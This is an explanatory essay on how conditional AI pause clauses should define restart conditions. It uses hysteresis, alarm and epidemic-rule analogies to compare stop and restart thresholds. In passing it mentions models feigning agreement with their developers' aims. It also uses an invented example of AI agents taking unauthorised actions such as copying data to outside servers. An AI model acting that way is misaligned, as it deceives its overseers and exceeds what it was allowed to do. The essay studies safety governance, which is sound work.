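# When a Conditional AI Pause Should End: Restart Thresholds and Hysteresis

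## What a conditional pause clause contains

A conditional pause clause is a written rule under which an AI developer stops specified work when a stated condition is met. AI companies have put such clauses in their published safety policies, and campaigners and researchers have proposed them for laws and agreements between states. Much of the writing about these clauses deals with the condition that starts the pause, but the condition that ends it matters at least as much because it determines how long the work stays stopped and what the developer has to achieve before resuming.

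### The work that can stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes several stages, and a developer can pause some of them while others continue. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, adjusting its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) until it predicts that data well. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks such as writing a working program, an automatic scorer or a person grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. The developer's staff often use a model before anyone outside has access, which is called internal use. Public release, if it happens, is the last stage.

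The stage of AI development that a pause should stop depends on the danger. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a model that can guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. If the developer cannot stop users from getting this help, it should withhold the model from its own staff as well as the public. Withholding the model does not stop thieves from copying its weights, however. For that risk, METR advised securing the existing weights as far as possible and building no more models with such abilities until security is adequate.

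In both cases, the developer lacks safeguards, which are the security, monitoring, training and access measures that reduce the risk from a model of a given capability. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for such requests.

Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model needs safeguards. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, defined a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do some task "if it were trying to", and a safety evaluation as a test of when it would actually try. He thought in 2023 that developers could do capability evaluations reliably with careful work, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations. A safety case, which is broader than any single test, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a specified activity (such as releasing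 a particular model to particular users) is acceptably safe.

### From a fixed length to a condition

The best-known call for a pause specified a length. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

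The letter did not tie the end of the pause to those protocols. A laboratory could have resumed after six months without any protocol and still have done what the signatories asked. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the coordination it had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and it defended the pause as a way of channelling political will.

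A fixed-length pause is easy to check, requires no agreement on a test, and lets companies know when they can start planning again. But reaching the end date doesn't show that the danger has gone. The institute's later Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for going ahead. That proposal has conditions for ending but no trigger for starting, since the ban would apply at once.

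Companies adopted the conditional version near the end of the six months. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the period ended. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the main commitment as pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever the company's ability to scale exceeds its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general account of such policies a week after Anthropic's policy came out. METR defines them as policies in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the point beyond which it would stop "until protective measures improve".

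Part of the appeal of a conditional pause was political. People who expected dangerous capabilities soon could support it because they thought it would take effect soon, and people who expected none could support it because they thought it would require little beyond some testing. METR made this argument openly. A month later, after complaints, it edited its page because readers might think it was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that all countries would reliably observe.

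Hubinger, who disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy, published his essay in the same weeks. He argued for conditional pauses on the grounds that anyone who wants a pause presumably has "some resumption condition in mind" and should therefore ask for that condition in writing. Someone with no such condition in mind wants a stop. This seems right by definition, though it counts against many company clauses as much as against the 2023 letter. Readers replied to the essay with roughly that complaint, saying that the policies of the time were vague about what would follow a failed test and that Anthropic's did not explicitly say a pause might have to last for years.

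In November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ministers at the UK's AI Safety Summit that each level of the company's policy had an "if-then" structure: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will neither deploy it nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place (Amodei, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Sixteen companies accepted a similar structure at a summit in Seoul the following May. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would define risk thresholds and develop or deploy a model further only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds.

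Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying deployment or development if it needs more time to put Y in place. The pause is a fallback, so a developer that prepares Y early enough never has to stop. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this general kind, and eight of them included conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

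### The six elements

METR's 2023 checklist for a good policy had five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. No single part covers restarting. "Protections" covers what the developer needs to contain the risk, and "response" covers its willingness to pause until those protections are in place. To work out when a pause ends, it is more useful to divide a clause into six elements: the trigger indicator, the stop threshold, the scope, the work done during the pause, the restart condition, and the person or body that decides.

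The trigger indicator is the quantity being measured. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, compared the candidates in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. Risk, such as the yearly probability of a disaster of a certain size, is closest to what people care about, but nobody can currently estimate it well for AI. Most companies have settled on capabilities as the compromise. A few define outcomes they refuse to allow and assess whether a model would enable a scenario that leads to one.

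The stop threshold is the value of that indicator at which work must halt. When the indicator is a dangerous ability, the threshold is usually called a capability threshold, and Karnofsky calls the ability itself a tripwire capability. His example is a model that could advise malicious actors well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures such an actor as someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for abilities that could plausibly emerge soon, that would need difficult safeguards, and that carried a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society over $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. His six candidates cover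 chemical and biological weapons (one for novices, one for state programs), persuasion, cyber operations by states, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and the automation of AI research.

Evaluators cannot test such an ability directly, because the test would involve making the weapon, so they set easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from the tripwire, but if it passes, the developer can no longer tell how close it is. Karnofsky proposes that developers leave a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. They could also prepare a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a complete, harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing would not prove that the model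 was dangerous, but he argues that the developer should then act as though it could be. The buffer also affects restarting, because it stops work at a sign of possible danger, and more testing might show that there was none.

The scope of a pause clause is the list of activities that must stop. The 2023 letter's scope was narrow, covering training runs for models beyond GPT-4 but not other AI research or products already on the market. Karnofsky's example is wider in one respect, because a developer that cannot protect a model that has crossed the tripwire should not even store it. He thinks this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. A clause that covers "development" without specifying whether this includes reinforcement learning on an existing model, or staff use of it, could allow a good deal of work to continue during the pause.

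Some clauses also specify what the developer should do during the pause, which affects how soon it can end. A developer that only waits has no reason to expect the risk to fall. METR suggested that a company pausing because its model can copy itself and survive without help should work on analyzing and reducing the risk. Hubinger hoped a halt would move staff and money from scaling to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because he wanted developers to continue with the most dangerous models only if they understood them.

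The restart condition is the value or standard that the developer must meet before work resumes. If it is a value of a measured indicator, it is a restart threshold. Amodei's version required certain safeguards to be in place, while the Seoul version required the remaining risk to be below a set level. A company might meet the first condition but not the second, because it could install every safeguard on its list and still judge the risk too high. In other cases nobody can write the standard down yet. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what a commitment from 2020 might have named as a trigger, such as a model that feigns agreement with its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done that or nearly done it, and that the appropriate mitigations are still unknown. METR had allowed for this problem in 2023. It wrote that for abilities that might lead to human extinction,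 a developer might commit to an indefinite pause, because adequate protection could depend on scientific advances that take a long and hard-to-predict time.

The last element of the clause is who decides that the threshold has been crossed and, later, that the restart condition has been met. This could be the chief executive, a board, an outside auditor or a regulator, and different parties can make the two decisions. In Anthropic's early arrangement, as Amodei described it, the policy was a formal directive of the board, and the officer responsible for compliance reported to an outside trust whose members had no financial stake in the company.

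The one other way out of a pause is an escape clause, which lets a developer resume work without meeting the restart condition. The Carnegie Endowment primer allows a developer to drop its commitments if a rival that does not observe them is close to building more capable models. METR accepted something similar, provided that the developer told its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

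### One clause, three restart dates

The following clause is invented, and it has three of the six elements:

> If a model in training succeeds in at least 20 percent of trials in our biological weapons evaluation, we will pause that model's training.

This clause has an indicator, a stop threshold and a scope, but no restart condition. Suppose the model succeeds in 22 percent of trials on 1 March, and the company pauses.

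On one reading, the pause lasts only as long as the condition that caused it. The company repeats the evaluation on 8 March, the model succeeds in 19 percent of trials, and training resumes that afternoon. The model has not changed during the week. In an evaluation with 100 trials, a model with a true success rate of 22 percent will score below 20 percent roughly one time in four by chance.

On a second reading, based on the clause's purpose, the pause should end when the company's safeguards are adequate. The company chose 20 percent because it believed its safeguards were inadequate for a model that capable. If better protection for the weights takes until September, training resumes then, even if the model still succeeds in 22 percent of trials.

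The strictest reading is literal: the company promised to pause and did not give itself permission to resume, so the pause lasts until someone amends the clause. That could happen as soon as the board next meets, or it may never happen.

All three readings are defensible, but the first puts the restart one week away, the second puts it six months away, and the third gives no date. If the drafters leave the choice open, the company will make it after the trigger, while an expensive training run sits idle and competitors keep working. Under those conditions, the company seems unlikely to choose the strictest reading very often.

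One more sentence in the clause, stating when work can resume, would remove the ambiguity, but the drafter has to choose the condition. The simplest option reuses the stop threshold, so work resumes when the score is below 20 percent. A stricter option keeps the same evaluation but requires a lower score, say 10 percent. In the gap between 10 and 20 percent, a company that never stopped can keep working, while one that stopped must stay paused. Engineers call this dependence on past state hysteresis. The clause could instead require a different kind of evidence, such as a safety case. One of the replies to Hubinger combined a lower threshold with a change of test in a made-up example, where a developer stops when a model scores above 20 on one test for deception and resumes when it scores below 10 on a different, more conservative test.

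A pause clause is easier to write, explain and check if it uses the same threshold for stopping and restarting. Every month of unnecessary delay also holds back whatever good the model would have done. A stricter or different test for restarting is therefore justified only if a return to the original threshold would be poor evidence that the danger has passed.

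## How separate stop and restart thresholds limit oscillation

A reading that falls back to the stop threshold can mislead a developer. It may have fallen by chance while the danger stayed the same, or the danger may have fallen only because work stopped, and will return when work resumes. In both cases the developer restarts, soon crosses the threshold again and has to stop again. Each stop interrupts a training run, restarting takes time, and staff who have seen several short pauses will probably take the next one less seriously.

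Engineers met this problem long before anyone proposed pausing AI, and their usual answer is to use two thresholds instead of one.

### The thermostat and the Schmitt trigger

*Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) models an air conditioner with a target temperature of 20 °C. The compressor starts when the room warms to 20.75 °C and stops when the room cools to 19.25 °C. Between those temperatures the compressor stays in its current state, so it doesn't switch on or off when the room crosses 20 °C. Cooling takes 20 minutes and warming takes 27, so the cycle repeats every 47 minutes.

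At 20 °C, then, the compressor is off if the room is warming and on if it is cooling. The thermostat is hysteretic because the compressor's state depends on which limit the room reached last, as well as on the current temperature. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, calls the interval between the limits the differential gap.

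With a single limit at 20 °C, the compressor would start just above it, cool the room slightly, stop, and start again moments later. Engineers call this chattering. According to *Ask the Experts* in IEEE Control Systems Magazine (2007), the purpose of hysteresis in a furnace thermostat is to prevent it.

The Schmitt trigger, a circuit that Otto Schmitt invented in 1934, does the same for electrical signals. Its output goes high when the input voltage rises above an upper threshold, goes low when the input falls below a lower one, and otherwise stays as it was. The circuit feeds part of its output back to its input side, so each switch moves the threshold that the input has to cross next.

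Designers use circuits with two switching thresholds to clean up noisy signals. If a voltage hovers near a single threshold, small random variations can flip the output back and forth many times. With two thresholds, noise can still flip the output once, but to flip it back, the noise has to move the voltage across the whole gap between the thresholds.

A pause clause can copy this rule directly. Let x be the latest reading of the trigger indicator, H the stop threshold and L the restart threshold, with L below H:

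- If work is running, stop when x is above H.
- If work is paused, restart when x is below L.
- Otherwise, stay as you are.

Unlike a single threshold, separate stop and restart thresholds leave a range in which the system stays in its current state. In the thermostat formula in *Relay Control*, a university course text, the controller repeats its previous output whenever the temperature is within a set distance of the target (typically 0.5 to 1 °F for home heating). Similarly, the software in NVIDIA's *ThunderAgent Scheduler Reference* starts pausing AI agents' programs at 95 percent of a memory budget, and by default it requires 10 percentage points of headroom below that before they resume.

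Because of the third line, an auditor cannot check compliance from the latest reading alone. If x lies between L and H, the rule could require either running or pausing, and the auditor needs the record of earlier readings to determine which.

The hypothetical biological weapons clause shows how much a gap between the stop and restart thresholds can help. If the developer may restart below 20 percent, it can repeat the test and have a good chance of getting an unchanged model through within a few weeks. With a restart threshold of 10 percent, the same model would pass less than one time in 500.

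### Switching caused by noise

A second example, with invented numbers, follows the switching over a year. A developer's AI agents carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The indicator is the number of serious unauthorised actions they take per 10,000 runs, such as copying data to an outside server without permission. The developer takes a reading every week and keeps running the agents in tests during a pause, because otherwise it would have no readings on which to base a restart.

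Suppose the true rate stays at 4. The readings vary around it with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between 3 and 5, and about 95 percent between 2 and 6. If the actions occur independently, noise of this size corresponds to roughly 40,000 runs a week, in which the developer would expect 16 incidents, give or take 4.

Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (2011), model factory alarms in a way that also fits this case. An alarm with two limits is always in one of two states, on or off, and each new reading has a fixed chance of moving it to the other. Here the states are paused and running. Let p be the chance that a reading is above H, and q the chance that it is below L. Work then runs for an average of 1/p weeks before it stops, and stays paused for an average of 1/q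 weeks before it restarts. A full cycle contains two switches, so

$$\text{switches per week} = \frac{2}{1/p + 1/q} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

With a single threshold at 4, each reading is as likely to be above the threshold as below it. Both p and q are 0.5, which gives half a switch per week, or about 26 a year. The developer therefore stops and restarts work about 13 times that year, even though the agents don't change.

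If the developer stops above 5 and restarts below 3, each threshold is one standard deviation from the true level. The chance of crossing the relevant threshold in a given week is about 16 percent, and the number of switches falls to about 8 a year. With a stop threshold of 6 and a restart threshold of 2, the weekly chance is about 2.3 percent, and the number of switches falls to about one a year. The drop is this steep because large errors are much rarer than small ones in normally distributed noise.

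The drawback for the developer is a longer wait to restart. Suppose work is paused under the widest rule and the true rate falls to 3, perhaps because staff have fixed a fault. Work can't restart until a reading falls below 2, which is one standard deviation below the new true rate. That happens in about 16 percent of weeks, so the average wait is about six weeks, with a roughly one in eight chance of waiting more than twelve. With a single threshold at 4, the average wait would be a little over one week.

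Stopping is delayed too, and this delay matters more for safety. If the true rate rises from 4 to 5 while work is running, the developer stops only after a reading above 6, which also takes about six weeks on average. If the rate instead jumps to 8, nearly every reading will be above 6, so work will almost certainly stop at the next one. A wide gap therefore slows the developer's response to small changes in danger but hardly delays the response to large ones.

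The two wider rules in this example raised the stop threshold as well as lowering the restart threshold. A developer that chose 4 because it considered anything higher unsafe could instead keep the stop threshold at 4 and restart only under 2. The formula then gives a little over two switches a year, nearly as steady as the widest rule. But p is now 0.5 and q is only 0.023, so a developer whose true rate is exactly at its limit would be paused about 96 percent of the time until it reduced that rate. For a safety rule, that seems closer to the right result than working half the year, though it would hold up work unnecessarily if the limit was too cautious. A later section discusses how large the gap should be given these tradeoffs.

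All these figures, like Adnan and colleagues' model, assume that each week's error is independent of the last. Real errors probably wouldn't be. If the developer uses the same tasks and automatic scorer every week, and the scorer misses one kind of unauthorised action, every reading will be too low. The readings will look steady and there may be little switching, but a gap between the thresholds won't correct the error.

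### Switching caused by feedback

In the noise example, pausing had no effect on the true rate. With a thermostat, by contrast, the room cools because the compressor is on and warms because it is off. Pausing could similarly affect an AI indicator. Suppose the developer keeps giving its agents new tools while work is running, and each tool allows kinds of misbehaviour that the monitoring staff do not yet cover. During a pause, the developer adds no tools and the staff catch up. When work resumes, the developer starts adding tools again.

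Say the true rate rises by 0.5 a week while work is running and falls by 1 a week while it is paused. These numbers are again illustrative, and this time there is no noise. With a stop threshold of 6 and a restart threshold of 2, the gap is 4. The rate takes eight weeks to climb from 2 to 6 and four weeks to fall back, so the developer stops once every 12 weeks, indefinitely. In general, for a gap G, a weekly rise r and a weekly fall f,

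$$\text{cycle length} = \frac{G}{r} + \frac{G}{f}$$

The cycle takes 12 weeks if the developer acts as soon as the rate crosses a threshold. If the developer reads the indicator only once a week, the rate overshoots both thresholds before anyone notices, and the cycle takes 15 weeks. Heating systems can overshoot in a similar way. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that a room keeps warming after the heating switches off, for example because the radiators still contain hot water.

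Widening the gap reduces switching much less with feedback than it did with noise. In the noise example, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 cut the switches from about 8 a year to about 1. With feedback, doubling the gap only doubles the length of the cycle, from 6 weeks to 12 or from 12 to 24. Work still runs for two-thirds of the time whatever the gap, because the rate falls twice as fast as it rises. If the developer widens the gap by raising the stop threshold, the rate climbs higher before each stop.

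Only a change that lasts beyond the pause can end the cycle. If the developer builds better monitoring during one pause, and this halves the weekly rise to 0.25, the running phase lasts 16 weeks instead of 8 and the full cycle lasts 20 weeks, but work still stops again. If the developer instead adopts a rule that no agent gets a new tool until the monitoring covers it, and this brings the weekly rise to zero, the rate stays where it was at the restart and the pauses end. The pauses would also end if the rate kept rising for a time but levelled off below 6.

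*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) draws a similar distinction in an economic model of AI risk. In it, a pause removes the danger of advancing to a stronger AI model only while the pause lasts, but the safety knowledge researchers build during that time still makes later AI models safer.

This is a problem for any restart condition that depends only on readings from the pause. In the example, the reading falls below 2 after four weeks whether or not the developer has addressed the cause. Whether there will be another pause depends on how fast the reading rises once work resumes, which nobody can observe while work is stopped. The developer can judge this indirectly by asking what changed during the pause and whether the change will last after it ends. Or it can resume a small part of the work and watch the indicator before resuming the rest. According to *The Law of Stop*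 (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems in operation, current provisions almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based reopening.

Noise and feedback can produce similar records of stops and starts, so a developer that has paused several times needs to find out which is causing them. Taking more measurements helps it do so. With four times as many runs a week, the noise in the first example would halve, and a two-threshold rule would produce far fewer false switches. In the feedback example, the cycle would continue as before, though the developer could measure it more precisely.

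### Persistence requirements, minimum pauses and averaging

A clause could also slow switching with a single threshold, by requiring the reading to stay on the other side of it for several periods before anyone acts. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) defines such a rule for systems that warn when a business process is likely to go wrong. The alarm goes off only if the predicted probability of a bad outcome stays above the threshold for a set number of consecutive events.

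Short delays of this kind can reduce hospital alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care study in which a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50 percent and a 19-second delay cut them by 67 percent. In trauma resuscitation, monitors recorded 316,688 alarms for 6,701 patients over a year, and a 5-second delay would have cut that number by 49 percent.

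In the noise example, suppose the developer keeps the single threshold at 4 but requires three consecutive readings above it to stop and three below it to restart. Each reading is like a coin toss, and getting three heads in a row takes 14 tosses on average. The developer would therefore switch every 14 weeks on average, or about 4 times a year instead of 26. The table compares this rule with several two-threshold rules under the same illustrative assumptions.

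| Rule | Switches a year if the true rate stays at 4 | Average weeks to restart if it falls to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 4 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Stop above 5, restart below 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Stop above 5.5, restart below 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Stop above 6, restart below 2 | 1 | 6.3 |
| One threshold at 4, three consecutive readings | 4 | 4.3 |

The rule with thresholds of 5.5 and 2.5 does slightly better than the three-reading rule on both measures. It also lets the developer react faster to a sudden, large rise, because one very high reading is enough to stop work. The three-reading rule always takes at least three weeks.

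But that comparison assumes the noise is normally distributed. If the scorer breaks one week and produces a reading of 12, a developer using either gap rule must stop, while a developer using the three-reading rule can continue and investigate the error. Persistence requirements are therefore better suited to occasional large errors, and gaps are better suited to constant small ones.

Adnan and colleagues worked out the delay that longer persistence requirements cause. They simulated a process whose readings average 0 when it is healthy and 2 when it is faulty, and set the alarm threshold at 0.67. An alarm that acted on every reading was on for about 25 percent of the time the process was healthy, and took 0.2 readings on average to detect a fault. When they required five consecutive readings both to raise the alarm and to clear it, the false alarm rate fell to 1 percent, but the average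 detection time rose to 7.7 readings.

The model allows the number of consecutive readings needed to raise the alarm to differ from the number needed to clear it. A pause clause could use this to stop work after a single reading above 4 and restart it only after three consecutive readings below 4. In the noise example, this rule gives six or seven switches a year, with work paused about 88 percent of the time. The extra caution delays restarting without delaying the stop.

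A minimum pause length delays restart based only on elapsed time. *Relay Control* calls the equivalent in heating systems "deadtime", a period after each switch during which the controller may not switch again. *Aggregate capacity of TCLs with cycling constraints* (2019), on appliances such as air conditioners, applies this kind of limit together with a temperature deadband, so the two can be combined.

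With a single threshold at 4 and a minimum pause of eight weeks, the noise example switches about nine times a year, and work is paused about 82 percent of the time. The rule is easy to write and check, and it guarantees staff some time to look for the cause. However, it does not use evidence from those eight weeks. A developer that finds and fixes a trivial fault on the second day must still wait. After the eight weeks, a single lucky reading is enough to restart work.

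Averaging readings before comparing them with a threshold reduces the noise. The average of four independent readings has half the standard deviation of a single one. If the developer recalculates the average of the last four weeks every week and compares it with a single threshold at 4, it still switches about 12 times a year, because successive averages share three of their four readings but can drift back and forth across the threshold. If it takes a fresh average every four weeks and decides only then, it switches six or seven times. An average also hides sudden changes for a while. One week at a rate of 8 after three weeks at 2 gives an average of 3.5, which is still below the threshold. Averaging therefore looks safer as a test for restarting than for stopping.

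None of these methods ends a cycle that feedback causes. In the feedback example, with weekly readings and a single threshold at 4, the developer would stop every three weeks. Requiring three consecutive readings lengthens the cycle to 12 weeks, but only because the rate moves further past the threshold in each direction, peaking above 5 before work stops. A minimum pause of four weeks also produces a 12-week cycle, but the rate peaks at 4.5 or lower because the developer still stops at the first high reading.

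Waiting for more evidence can cause oscillation in a system with feedback. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for organisations that run many AI agents, warns that if a system reacts too slowly, its corrections arrive after conditions have changed, so they can cause sustained or growing oscillation.

Public health agencies, stock exchanges and medical trial boards combine several of these devices in their stop and restart rules. All of the devices depend on the indicator falling at some point during a pause, but a measure of what a model can do may never fall.

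## Stop and restart rules in epidemics, markets and medical research

Governments, stock exchanges and regulators already have rules for suspending an activity and resuming it later. In an epidemic or a falling market, the indicator that triggered the suspension can recover while the suspension lasts. In a drug trial it usually can't, because a toxic drug is just as toxic after six months on hold. To resume, the company has to add precautions or give the regulator new evidence. Experiments on dangerous viruses raise the same problem, and so do AI models with dangerous capabilities.

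### Intensive-care triggers in Britain

In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London simulated a two-threshold rule for COVID-19 in Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. Social distancing and school closures began when the weekly number of new COVID-19 cases diagnosed in British intensive care units rose above an "on" trigger, and ended when it fell below a lower "off" trigger. The "on" trigger was the stop threshold for ordinary life, and the "off" trigger was the restart threshold. Isolation of people with symptoms and quarantine of their households continued throughout.

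The team chose intensive care because testing was most complete among the sickest patients. But new restrictions take two to three weeks to show up in hospital numbers, because infected people take time to become seriously ill. A government using this rule would see cases keep rising after it acted, so it would have to set the trigger low enough to allow for the increase.

The table gives the simulated deaths in Great Britain over two years, assuming that the government used all four measures and that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nothing changed. With no measures, the model predicted 510,000 deaths.

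| Restrictions start above (intensive-care cases a week) | Deaths if they end at 25% of that number | Deaths if they end at 50% | Deaths if they end at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| 200 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| 400 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 51,000 |

A lower restart threshold saved lives at every level. It also made each period of restrictions longer, but the team found that it did not change the total share of time under restrictions. The feedback example with AI agents behaved the same way. Infections grow and shrink exponentially, however, so the length of the cycle depends on the ratio of the two thresholds instead of the difference between them. If cases grow at a constant rate g without restrictions and shrink at a constant rate d with them, then for a stop threshold H and a restart threshold L,

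$$\text{cycle length} = \ln\left(\frac{H}{L}\right)\left(\frac{1}{g}+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Ending restrictions at 25 percent of the stop threshold rather than 50 percent doubles the length of each cycle. Cases are then low for more of the two years, so fewer people die, even though restrictions are in force for the same share of that time.

The stop threshold had a larger effect on deaths. With restrictions ending at 25 percent, lowering the stop threshold from 400 cases a week to 60 cut deaths by more than three-quarters, while the share of time under restrictions rose only from 71 to 78 percent. In an epidemic that grows exponentially, a government that waits has to impose much the same restrictions later, with more people already infected.

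These results come from a simulation, and Britain never used the rule. The government imposed a national lockdown on 23 March 2020 and then set five tests for easing it, none of which had a numerical threshold. Even in the simulation, the cycle continued until a vaccine was available, and the team thought that could take 18 months or more.

An AI developer could use a rule of this kind for an indicator that falls when the developer stops or changes the work, such as the rate of unauthorised actions by its agents. It would have to count incidents per run, because a pause lowers the total just by reducing the number of runs. The rule would not work for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, because that ability does not decline while the developer waits, so work would never restart.

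### Germany's emergency brake

Germany put an automatic rule into law a year later. The "federal pandemic emergency brake" took effect on 23 April 2021, according to *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on its ruling. The rule used the seven-day incidence, the number of new infections per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. If the incidence was above 100 in a city or district on three consecutive days, a night curfew, limits on private meetings and other restrictions applied there from the second day afterwards. The restrictions ended on the second day after five consecutive working days below 100.

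The stop and restart thresholds were therefore the same, but the persistence requirements differed. *Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2021), a parliamentary motion against the law, reprints the enacted text, which contains two more details about the five-day count. The count could begin only on the day after the restrictions took effect, and Sundays and public holidays neither counted towards the five days nor interrupted them.

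Suppose a district was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The restrictions would begin on Friday. The first five working days below 100 could then be Saturday and Monday to Thursday, since German law treats Saturday as a working day. The restrictions would end on the following Saturday, after eight days. If they had begun on a Sunday, they could have ended after seven. The rule created a minimum pause of about a week, although lawmakers had not written one into it.

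The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zum Schutz der Bevölkerung bei einer epidemischen Lage* (2021), the bill as the governing parties introduced it, gives the reasons for the rule. The parties chose incidence because it gives the earliest warning, well before hospital admissions and deaths rise, and because the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, published it daily. Counting cases over seven days also smoothed out differences in reporting between weekdays. They chose a threshold of 100 partly because local measures began at 50, so a doubling suggested that those measures had failed, and partly because health offices often could no longer trace contacts at that level. The general part of the explanatory memorandum does not explain why lifting the restrictions took more days than imposing them.

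Requiring three consecutive days gave limited protection against false alarms, because successive seven-day totals share six days of data. If a district of 100,000 people had a steady 95 cases a week and its health office reported ten old cases in one day, those ten would stay in the total for a week. The incidence would be 105 on seven consecutive days, and the brake would apply although infections had not risen. An AI developer would have the same problem if it averaged its readings over several weeks and then required three consecutive high averages.

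The law also set different thresholds for different activities. When incidence was above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person, and between 100 and 165 they could teach pupils in alternating groups. Non-essential shops could admit customers with an appointment and a negative test until incidence had been above 150 for three days. Each threshold had its own five-day rule for lifting the restriction. As infections fell, a district could therefore reopen its schools in part, then its shops by appointment, and finally everything else the brake had closed.

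Infections fell, and the law expired on 30 June 2021. It's hard to know how much of the fall was due to the law, since vaccination was speeding up and the weather was getting warmer. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that no place in Germany had been under the restrictions for the whole of the roughly two months the law was in force. The court upheld the curfews and contact restrictions as proportionate, partly because the law lasted only a short time and the restrictions applied only where incidence was high and ended after it fell. A legal duty to pause AI work might similarly be easier to defend if it came with clear conditions for ending the pause, although courts in other countries apply different tests.

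The brake also separated measuring cases from deciding on restrictions. Local health offices reported cases, the Robert Koch Institute published the totals, and the statute imposed the restrictions without any official having to order them. AI companies, by contrast, often run the evaluations that would trigger their own pauses.

However, a fixed threshold can become outdated during a pause. The Deutscher Bundestag bill gave the example of a country where half the population is vaccinated, so an incidence of 100 in the whole population corresponds to about 200 among the unvaccinated. Similarly, the same score on an AI evaluation could indicate a different level of danger after the developer gives the model new tools or changes its safeguards.

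### Stock-market halts

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index moves by a set amount in a day. China introduced one at the start of January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. The United States has used its current version since 2013.

| | China, January 2016 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Index | CSI 300 | S&P 500 |
| Direction | Rise or fall | Fall only |
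| First halt | 5 percent, for 15 minutes | 7 percent, for 15 minutes |
| Second halt | 7 percent, for the rest of the day | 13 percent, for 15 minutes |
| Third halt | None | 20 percent, for the rest of the day |

The percentages are changes from the previous day's close. In the United States, the 7 and 13 percent halts apply only before 3:25 pm, and each can happen only once a day.

On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the Chinese rule, the index fell 5 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within minutes of reopening, the day's loss reached 7 percent and the market closed for the day. The same thing happened on 7 January, with less than half an hour of trading in total. The securities regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

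The US circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Each time, the index had fallen 7 percent, and its loss did not reach 13 percent that day.

Both countries' rules reopen the market after a set time, whether or not prices have recovered, so the timer alone can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the next halt was closer in China. After a 5 percent fall, Chinese investors knew that another 2 points would close the market until the next day. American investors at 7 percent had another 6 points before the next halt, which would last only 15 minutes. The comparison can't isolate this cause, though, because individual investors dominate the Chinese market, and many investors that week expected a ban on share sales by large shareholders to expire.

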